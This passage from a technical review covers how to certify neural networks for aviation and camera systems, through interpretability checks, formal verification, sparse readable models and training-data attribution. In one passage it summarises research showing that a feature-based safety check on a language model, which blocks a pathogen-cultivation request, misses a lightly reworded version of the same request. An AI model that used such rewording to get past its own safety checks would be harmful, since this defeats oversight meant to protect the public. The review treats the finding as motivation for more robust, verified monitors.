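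Removal is an imperfect check because other parts of the network may take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. A second check is to see where unmodified real inputs lie along the direction. If the direction is genuine, inputs with and without a carry already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. In the misleading case, all the real inputs lay in a neutral region, and only the swap moved them out of it.

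### What an assessor should ask for

These findings suggest conditions that an applicant can meet with existing methods, preferably agreed before anyone runs the analysis.

1. **A stated class of mappings.** The applicant says whether the search covers single neurons, rotations or all linear mappings. They then repeat it with the same class on a network with random weights and with a design that nobody believes. If either passes, the class is too permissive. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under swaps does not by itself say where a network represents each variable. An applicant who wants to trace a requirement to a place in the network should therefore show that each variable has its own separate part.
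2. **Held-out inputs of a new kind.** The test uses airports, roads or signs that played no part in finding the explanation. The applicant reports the number of independent inputs, the number of mismatches and the resulting limit for each important condition.
3. **Repeated runs.** The applicant trains the replacement network from several seeds and reports how often each feature named in a trace link recurs. This can be expensive. Barez and colleagues put the cost of cross-layer transcoders for a language model with nine billion parameters at about 3,844 hours on a high-end processor, so five runs would take about 19,000. A camera network with a few million parameters should need far less.
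4. **A fixed method of ablation.** The applicant chooses one method for the main score and also reports the others. They disable the circuit as well as everything outside it, to show that the network needs the circuit.
5. **An account of the remainder.** The applicant lists the layers that the explanation does not cover, the size of the error terms and the inputs on which it does worst.

The part of a network that the explanation doesn't cover is the hardest to account for. When tests never reach a statement in conventional software, the developer can explain why the statement is there or delete it. An applicant can do neither with the unexplained part of a network, because nobody knows what it contains and removing it would change the network's outputs. The explanation is not evidence that this part is harmless, so the applicant has to limit the harm it could do by other means, such as a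 monitor or an independent second system.

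## Proving an explanation correct, or building a network that can be read

The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out still affect the network's outputs. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving properties of the outputs directly, which doesn't require knowing what each part does. If they want an explanation, they can try to prove that it matches the network, or train a network that people can read from the start.

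### Proofs that need no explanation

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. The engineer gives the network, the range of inputs and a forbidden output to a program called a verifier. The verifier proves that no input in the range leads to the forbidden output, finds one that does (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

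The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified avionics. Researchers then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 rectified linear units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

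Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore used a verifier to check ten properties (*Reluplex*, 2017). A rectified linear unit is either on or off. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so standard methods can find any forbidden output.

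Checking every on-off pattern would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the verifier also calculates the range of values each unit can receive. If a unit receives 2*x* − 3 and *x* lies between 0 and 1, the result is always negative, so the unit is always off and the verifier can ignore the case where it is on. Katz and colleagues found that trying both states for about 10% of the units often settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

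| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| With an intruder close and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
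| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The remedy was to retrain the network.

### What verifiers can handle now

In 2017, verifying the property about distant intruders took an average of 2.7 hours for each network that passed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of these questions resemble ordinary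 requirements because they specify the range in which the prediction must lie when the inputs lie in certain ranges.

Camera networks are harder to verify, partly because nobody can define the set of all images that contain a stop sign. Engineers usually settle for checking local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same when every pixel may change by a small amount. For three traffic-sign networks in the competition, the best tool found counterexamples to 36 of 45 such properties, and no tool proved any of the 45. One of these networks had classified 96% of German test signs correctly.

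Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. One classifier in the competition labels 57% of small photographs correctly, but only 35% have a label that is both correct and provably unchanged when each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changes by up to 8. The best tool settled 63% of 60 questions about classifiers of this kind. This figure understates its usual performance because the questions were chosen to include some that the tool had already failed to settle. In a wider trial of 60,000 questions, it timed out on 5%.

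The number of parameters matters less than one might expect. The best tool proved all 18 properties of a classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed only one pixel to change.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on an aircraft rounds its numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin might fail in operation.

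If engineers can write a requirement as a formula, a proof does the first job of a trace better than testing can. Verification can also expose some unjustified behaviour. Suppose an engineer checks whether the altitude function returns true at every altitude above 2,500 feet, whatever the state of the maintenance flag. The verifier would return a counterexample in which the flag is on, which would reveal the stray check. But verification can reveal only behaviour that violates a property somebody wrote down, and it does not justify any particular weight.

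A counterexample shows that a fault exists, but not which part of the network to repair. Engineers can reuse the same properties after retraining, but must prove them all again. An independent reviewer can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network, but when the verifier reports a proof, the reviewer normally has to trust it or run a different verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

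### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers usually treat a network as arithmetic, without using any explanation of how it works. Understanding how it works might make it possible to prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all.

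The researchers found that the transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number they attend to most, and that the order of the four numbers hardly matters. They used these findings to skip most of the work. For example, they proved that if a transformer is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related, more varied inputs.

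| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the transformer's structure and the finding about order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately right. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most, so a poor explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. This is stricter than the usual tests of a circuit, which set the parts of the network outside the circuit to zero or to an average. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for transformers whose weights fitted the simplified description more closely.

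This property is attractive to a certifier, who could judge an explanation by the guarantee it supports rather than by how plausible it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge mechanistic explanations, presents the method as a test for any such explanation, regardless of how researchers found it.

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues simplified several of a transformer's matrices separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The transformers they studied had a single layer, and the problem would probably be much worse in a deep network. The method also needs a formal definition of the right answer for every input, which is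 easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "contains a pedestrian".

### Proving that an explanation matches the network

Engineers who cannot define the right answer can still try to prove that the explanation and the network agree. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues give the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. In a second kind of proof, the parts outside the circuit may take any values they can reach over a range of inputs, which avoids the unrealistic states that setting them to zero can cause.

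They also define how small a circuit has to be before every part of it counts as necessary, which matters for the second job of a trace. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by exclusive or. One part gives the right answer, and the other two are copies of the same irrelevant input, so they cancel out. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so a reviewer who removed one part at a time would conclude that all three were needed, even though the circuit still gives the right answer with both copies removed. Even this weaker check, on one part at a time, can take a number of verifier runs that grows with the square of the number of parts.

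Ladner and Althoff applied formal verification to the replacement networks that researchers use to read language models. They first showed why ordinary testing is not enough. In their example, an automated safety check reads the most active features and blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen. If the request is slightly reworded, the most active features describe workplace culture instead, and the check would let it through.

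They measured this effect in five families of language model by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a chosen target word, or having another model rephrase the whole sentence. They then compared lists of the 20 most active features before and after the change. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so 0.37 means the lists share about 11 features and 0.13 means they share fewer than five. The table gives averages over all layers.

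| Language model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
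| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap fell to 0.27 after one word was replaced with a synonym and to 0.05 after a full paraphrase. The researchers could try only a limited number of rewordings, so others could lower the overlap further.

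Some of this change may be legitimate. Swapping every content word for a dictionary synonym can alter a sentence's meaning, and the language models are themselves sensitive to small changes in wording. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful explanation should differ too.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured whether the replacement network keeps matching the model. They call the two δ-equivalent on a set of activations if, for every *h* in the set:

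- for a sparse autoencoder, maxᵢ |hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ
- for a transcoder, maxᵢ |MLP(h)ᵢ − TC(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

Here SAE(*h*) is the autoencoder's reconstruction, MLP is the part of the layer that the transcoder replaces, and TC is the transcoder. No number may be wrong by more than δ. If an autoencoder rebuilds the activations (2.0, −1.0) as (1.9, −0.7), the largest error is 0.3, so δ must be at least 0.3. The set is infinite because it includes the activations from every reworded sentence and all the blends between them, so checking it requires a verifier.

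The smallest valid δ lies between the largest error a deliberate search can find and the smallest bound the verifier can prove. Both figures rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the replacement networks actually fit worse there.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce the whole range of possible errors, not just those on ordinary sentences. The proven limit on its error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. Yet the verifier could guarantee that a feature would survive rewording for only two or three of the top 20. A developer who traced a requirement to any of the others would have no proof that the link held for a slightly different input.

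The proofs also cover one layer at a time. Joining them into a proof about the whole model requires every possible output of one layer to fall inside the set of inputs the verifier checked for the next. For layer 6, that set is still about five times too small. Even a perfect match would not make the explanation complete, because the replacement network might have no feature for an unsafe behaviour, and nobody reading the features would notice it.

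### Inputs that guarantee an answer

Formal methods can also improve post-hoc explanations. Instead of scoring the inputs, a formal explanation names a set of them that is sufficient for the answer. In symbols, a set *S* is sufficient for the network's answer *f(x)* if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′ in which x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

The invented aircraft detector outputs contrast plus twice the movement, capped at 1. Fixing movement at 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the contrast, so movement alone is a sufficient explanation. Contrast alone is also sufficient, because fixing it at 1 guarantees the same output whatever the movement. Both explanations are correct, so proving that an explanation is correct does not prove that it is the only correct one.

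A program can find a sufficient set by starting with every input fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether the network's answer could now change, and if it could, the program fixes that input again. Ladner and Althoff contrast such guarantees with Anchors, a method that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling and so can miss an exception.

For the stop-sign detector, an engineer could let all the pole's pixels vary and keep the face of the sign fixed. A successful proof would show that no permitted change to the pole could alter the answer for that image, which is much stronger evidence than a saliency map. But its value depends on which changes are permitted. If the pixels may change only slightly, the proof does not cover an image with no pole. If they may take any value, most of the resulting images are meaningless noise, and the network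 may need nearly the whole picture fixed to keep its answer. The engineer also has to repeat the proof for each image.

### Models that people can read

Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation which matched a model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends avoiding separate explanations and using models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She also disputes that such models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

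A reviewer could treat a short list of learned rules much like ordinary code and ask which requirement justifies each rule. The argument is less helpful for camera systems because a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would not recognise a pedestrian. It also applies less clearly to circuits, because a circuit describes parts of the original network and does not have to be a second model that makes the same predictions.

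Concept bottleneck models, proposed in 2020, are a compromise. The first part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, and the second part uses only those estimates to reach an answer. A stop-sign detector might estimate whether an object is octagonal, whether it is red and whether it carries the word "STOP". Developers can write a requirement for each concept and test it separately. If each estimate must be yes or no, the second part has only eight possible inputs, so a reviewer can check them all.

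If the estimates are continuous, they can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. For example, the network might output 0.83 for "red" when there is a pole and 0.81 when there is not, and the second part could learn to use the difference. Forcing the estimates to be yes or no largely prevents this, but may reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. People also have to label the concepts in the training images. The part that estimates "red" is still an unreadable network, which could have learned to rely on the pole.

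Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention training also builds a design into the network. Before training, engineers choose which neurons will carry each variable of the design. They adjust the weights until swapping those neurons' values between inputs changes the network's answers as the design predicts. The written design therefore exists before the network, as in ordinary software. This method could also ease Salay and colleagues' worry that retraining rearranges a network's parts, since the engineers can assign the same neurons every time.

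However, a network can learn to pass only the swaps used in training, and unassigned neurons may affect the answer in ways that aren't part of the design. An assessor would still need to check for both.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

Designers can also make a network readable without specifying what it should compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models by setting most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

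The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without raising the error above a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

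The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the string. A person can check every connection, the way a reviewer checks a short function.

Another circuit shows how such a reading can help find faults. To decide whether to close one list bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would fail to detect that it was inside a nested list. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation helped the researchers find both a fault and its cause, which saliency maps rarely do.

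Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some neurons in these circuits also have other roles elsewhere in the training data. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making the weights sparser makes a model easier to read but less capable. Using larger models eases this trade-off, though the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

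Gao and colleagues consider the method infeasible for the most capable language models. That limit matters less in certification, where many networks are far smaller. But an aircraft's computer might not be able to run even a small network if it required 100 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues also did not test the method on images.

They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that people could read the first to understand the second. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Developers could then deploy the ordinary model, which is cheaper, but they would again depend on a replacement that might not match it.

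*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, is the closest anyone has come to reading a network weight by weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models. The zeros need no explanation, so most of the weight file becomes readable. This could support the second job of a trace, although someone would still have to link each weight to a requirement.

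### Whether such problems need a network

Any programmer can write a function that finds the largest of four numbers or closes a quotation mark. Aravantinos and Diehl argued that people use networks for tasks where they cannot program a solution, so success on such simple functions is weak evidence of success on those tasks.

But a network can also be useful for a problem that engineers know how to program, as ACAS Xu shows. Its developers already had a conventional solution, and the networks were attractive because they needed far less memory. Like the cruise-altitude network from Collins Aerospace, they are compact versions of functions that people already understand. Formal verification has the most to offer in these cases because engineers can write meaningful properties for the networks. Weight-sparse training suits them less well because the extra computation could cancel out the saving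 that justified using a network.

A camera system needs a neural network for only part of its task. It needs one to recognise a stop sign, but "brake if there is a sign ahead and the car is moving" is easy to program. A developer can limit the network to perception, give each of its outputs a named meaning, and write the rest as ordinary code. The developer can then trace requirements through the code as usual, as far as the network's outputs. Robustness proofs can cover small changes to chosen images, but most of the evidence about the network still has to come from its tests and training data.

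## Tracing behaviour to training data instead of code

Training data are easier to review than weights. A reviewer can open an image, see a stop sign half hidden by leaves and judge whether its label is right. But "data traceability" has two meanings, and an applicant who satisfies only one can easily appear to satisfy both.

Data records show which images, labels, settings and code produced a model, and developers can keep them today with ordinary version-control tools. Training-data attribution estimates which of the images made the model behave as it does. It is still a research problem, although methods have improved a great deal since 2025. If a detector misses a stop sign on a wall because it learned to rely on poles, complete records will list all 52,000 training images but will not identify the ones that caused this reliance.

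### What can stand in for low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the missing low-level requirements with everything training software needs to generate the weights: the training dataset, the network's architecture and the learning configuration. The configuration includes the random seeds, the software and hardware versions, and the loss function.

Dmitriev and colleagues used the trained network itself as the replacement. Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal is more useful to a reviewer, who can ask the people who chose the data and settings why they chose them. It is still a weaker basis than a written requirement such as LLR-12.1, which determines the right answer at every altitude, because 52,000 labelled photographs determine the right answer only for those photographs.

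Linking a requirement to the data is also difficult. Suppose the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns. Every image in the dataset shows a town, so every image traces to the requirement, and the links don't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement.

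If too many images trace to one part, the part is too broad to justify each image, and if too few do, the division is too fine for anyone to find enough images for every part. Aravantinos and Diehl let each project set these limits. They also let developers write or change the model after collecting the data, because only the final documents have to agree. This is practical, but a developer who has no pictures of signs on walls could delete that category, so a reviewer should also ask for earlier versions of the model.

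### Tracing each trial to the one it improved on

A domain coverage model does not explain why the network has 19 layers instead of 12. Engineers usually make such choices by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the trials. The team agrees on one measure of quality, keeps every version of the network, and links each new version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score. A reviewer can then check that each change was an improvement. If the team changes the measure, it has to recheck every change.

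A developer could cheat by claiming that the final network was a lucky first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple networks and grow by small steps, such as one layer at a time. They concede that this may be too restrictive, since some designs work only once they are large. The trials may also contain trade secrets that a supplier doesn't want to show its customers.

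They reject outright the idea of tracing training examples to individual weights. Training software could automatically record which examples influenced each weight most, but a reviewer who followed such a link would arrive at a number that nobody can interpret.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl included the anonymous reviews as an appendix. One reviewer liked the idea of tracing trials but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is correct, because a category with 3,000 images of signs at dusk shows that the developers thought about dusk, but only tests can show that the detector works then. An empty category is more informative, because it shows that the network has had no chance to learn something it needs.

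### The records EASA asks for

EASA turns much of this into objectives in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. The applicant captures data quality requirements before collecting any data, then checks the data against those requirements at each step.

| Objective | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | The parameters of the ODD, traced to the operating conditions of the wider system |
| DA-04 | Data quality requirements, including origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness and independence |
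| DM-01 to DM-05 | Data sources, labels that meet the requirements, and a description of all cleaning and preparation |
| DM-06 | Separate datasets for training, validation and testing |
| DM-07 | Checks on the data, including traceability to their source |
| DM-08 | A final check that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate |
| CM-01 | Version control of the data and of the tools that transformed them |

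Under DM-07, the applicant should be able to trace each dataset back to the original data through every intermediate version, and to reproduce each operation. For example, a team might crop its photographs and delete 400 blurred ones. A reviewer who repeats these steps on the originals should get the same dataset. The reviewer can also check whether most of the deleted photographs showed signs at dusk.

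Choices about data, such as ignoring signs less than 20 pixels wide, can also create derived requirements. As under DO-178C, EASA wants the team to report these requirements to the people who assess safety.

The records may not trace training data to its original source. An applicant who buys data may treat a later stage as its origin, after explaining how the supplier managed the source. An applicant who reuses a trained model must assess the effect of reusing it and check that adequate documentation exists. For the road-sign detector that Hawkins describes, that documentation would have to cover the truck images.

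### From operating conditions to data requirements

The ODD serves much the same purpose in EASA's guidance as the domain coverage model does for Aravantinos and Diehl. It can include sensor details, such as blur from a vibrating camera, and its ranges can depend on one another. But EASA doesn't tell developers what format to use or how to arrive at the definition, as Werner (2025) points out in the thesis *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, which proposes a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* also addresses this gap, using model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a system in linked models instead of separate documents.

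As parameters are added, a complete ODD soon becomes too large to fill with data. EASA's suggested methods for checking completeness include dividing each parameter into intervals and counting the data points in every combination. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A dataset of 52,000 images would supply about one image for every 190 combinations.

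EASA asks that the evaluation of the trained model cover all pairs of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, and 52,000 evenly spread images would put about 2,080 in each combination. This coverage is achievable, but it leaves out combinations of three parameters, such as low sun, haze and snow together.

Some conditions don't fit into intervals. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible image background, and suggests statistical methods that compare whole datasets. Its research project on the subject concluded that judging completeness takes extensive expert work in most cases.

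Practical guidance is still being published. In May, the research project JARVIS (2026) published a white paper on managing a dataset from acquisition to maintenance, with lessons from its own use cases. The publishers of ED-324/ARP6983 plan to release it at the end of 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

### Estimating the effect of one example

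EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators in 2026 that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Data records cover that connection only as a whole. Researchers use attribution to try to divide it among individual training examples, by estimating how the model would differ if developers had trained it without some of them.

Tracing a measured behaviour to a training image that people can inspect avoids the problem with weight-to-data traces, because neither end of the link requires anyone to interpret a neuron.

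The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain and compare the results. Doing this for each of 52,000 images would take 52,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function. They give each example *j* an importance *wⱼ*, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. They then calculate how fast the result changes as *wⱼ* moves slightly from 1, and assume that it keeps changing at that rate until *wⱼ* reaches 0.

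For simple models the rate has a formula. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the total loss, Σ wⱼℓⱼ(θ). At the minimum, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out:

Σ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ) = 0

If *wⱼ* changes a little, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating the equation gives:

∇ℓⱼ + H × dθ/dwⱼ = 0, so dθ/dwⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

*H* is the curvature of the total loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes with θ. Removing the example lowers *wⱼ* by 1, so the estimated change in θ is +H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ.

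The estimate is easiest to check by hand for the mean of a few numbers, which is the value of θ that minimises the sum of the squared distances (xⱼ − θ)². The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. For the point 10, the slope of the loss is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12. Each point contributes 2 to the curvature, so *H* is 8. The estimated effect of removing 10 is therefore −12/8 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

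| Removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

The estimate is too small because the remaining points gain weight as the removed point loses it. When one of the four points is removed, the estimate is always three quarters of the true change, so it still ranks the points correctly. With 50,000 points, the error would be only 0.002%. The last row shows an error that a larger dataset would not reduce. The method adds up the separate effects of the removed points, and when half the data are removed, its estimate is only half the true change.

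### Why deep networks strain the method

The formula assumes that training ends at one well-defined minimum, but a deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes. The curvature, *H*, is also impractical to calculate exactly. For a small image classifier with 10 million parameters, *H* would have 100 trillion entries.

The straight-line assumption can also fail. If training is not smooth, a tiny change in an example's importance can produce a quite different network, and no simple estimate will predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that many standard training routines have this problem.

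Several papers, including "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" by Basu, Pope and Feizi, have been cited as evidence that estimates of how training data affects a model's behaviour typically correlate only moderately with what happens when the model is retrained. The estimates can also be badly wrong about the size of the effect.

Random seeds cause a different difficulty. Training the same network twice on the same data, but with different starting weights or a different order of images, gives two different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction into two terms:

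error = (prediction − average result over seeds)² + variance between seeds

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. Suppose that removing a batch of images raises a detector's miss rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, while the miss rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If engineers retrain once with the images and once without, the difference has a standard error of 0.42 points, which is too large to detect the effect. They would need about 18 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points.

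A certifier normally cares about the one model that will enter service. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the seed and the order of the data, and ask how that particular model would have turned out with different examples. This removes the variance between seeds, so a perfect answer is possible in principle. But an image that strongly influences one model may matter less to a model trained with another seed, so engineers who want lessons for future training should average over several seeds.

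### TRAK and MAGIC

Until recently, the leading methods avoided the full calculation. TRAK takes gradients from several saved copies of a model and compresses them with random projections. EK-FAC puts more work into approximating the curvature. MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, calculates the influence function exactly by going back through the training run:

1. Engineers train the network with all randomness fixed, and keep enough saved states to reconstruct each step.
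2. They choose a measurement, such as the loss on one test image, and calculate how it depends on the final weights.
3. They move back one training step at a time, calculating how each example used in that step affected the measurement.
4. They add up each example's effects over all the steps.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed many random subsets of the training data, retrained each time, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means that the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and 0 means that they did no better than guessing. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, against about 0.25 for the older methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were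 also close to the real values, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

These scores are a large advance, but they come from experiments that removed training data at random. An engineer is more likely to ask about a chosen group, such as every image taken at dusk. Such images affect the network in similar ways, so the straight-line estimate may be less accurate for them. The experiments also only removed data, whereas engineers usually repair a detector by adding data.

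Each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing 500 separate errors would therefore take the computation of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, which is feasible for a small camera network but not for a large one.

The training must also be smooth, which often means changing it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which MAGIC builds on, had to modify learning algorithms for this reason. Before training the network that will be certified, an applicant should therefore decide whether to use MAGIC. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then leaves out everything the network learned before that point. It would likewise miss any influence of the truck images behind the road-sign detector.

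MAGIC also depends on good data records, because nobody can go back through a training run without the exact dataset, the order of the images, the seeds and the software versions.

### Lower cost and proven error limits

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation required. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SPELL. One backward pass can measure any weighted sum of predictions as easily as a single prediction, so SPELL chooses a small number of informative sums and estimates the individual predictions from them. The table compares SPELL with MAGIC on 500 test cases, using the same kind of score.

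| Network | Data removed | MAGIC, 500 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | SPELL, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods in the comparison, but it loses more than half of MAGIC's accuracy to save 90% of the passes. At that accuracy, it can do little more than suggest images for an engineer to look at. In the same comparison, MAGIC averaged 0.91 over several seeds on the image classifier, somewhat below the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported, and its score fell further when 5% of the data were missing. For the language model, Chen and colleagues traced only the last stage of training, which used 2,048 examples and began from a fixed pretrained model.

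A certifier may not need 500 separate traces. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, and estimates how giving each demonstration more or less weight would change one overall measure of performance. Engineers could do the same for a requirement by measuring the detector's average loss on all the test images of half-hidden signs. A single backward pass would then show how much each training image helped or harmed performance on that requirement. This is probably the closest thing to a causal trace between a requirement and the data. The measure has to vary smoothly, so engineers would have to use the loss in place of "detects the sign in 95% of frames".

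*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) offers a guarantee instead of a correlation. Its method does most of the computation in advance, then predicts how deleting any set of training examples would affect any chosen measurement, within a stated error and with a stated probability. An assessor could use that error bound in an argument much more readily than a score of 0.91. But the proof assumes that training is stable in a precise mathematical sense, and an applicant would have to show that this is true of their network.

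### What data can justify

Records and attribution contribute to different jobs of a trace.

| Job of a trace | Data records | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Show that every requirement is implemented | Show that relevant data exist, though only tests show that the network learned from them | Adds little to the tests |
| Show that every part is justified | Justify images and design choices, but no weight | Does not apply to parts of the network |
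| Show where a fault lies | Reveal missing conditions and faulty preparation | Ranks the training examples behind a known error |
| Show what a change affects | Show exactly what changed between versions | Predicts the effect of removing data on a chosen measurement |
| Let an independent reviewer check | Strong, if the reviewer can reproduce the dataset | Possible, if the reviewer can repeat the training |

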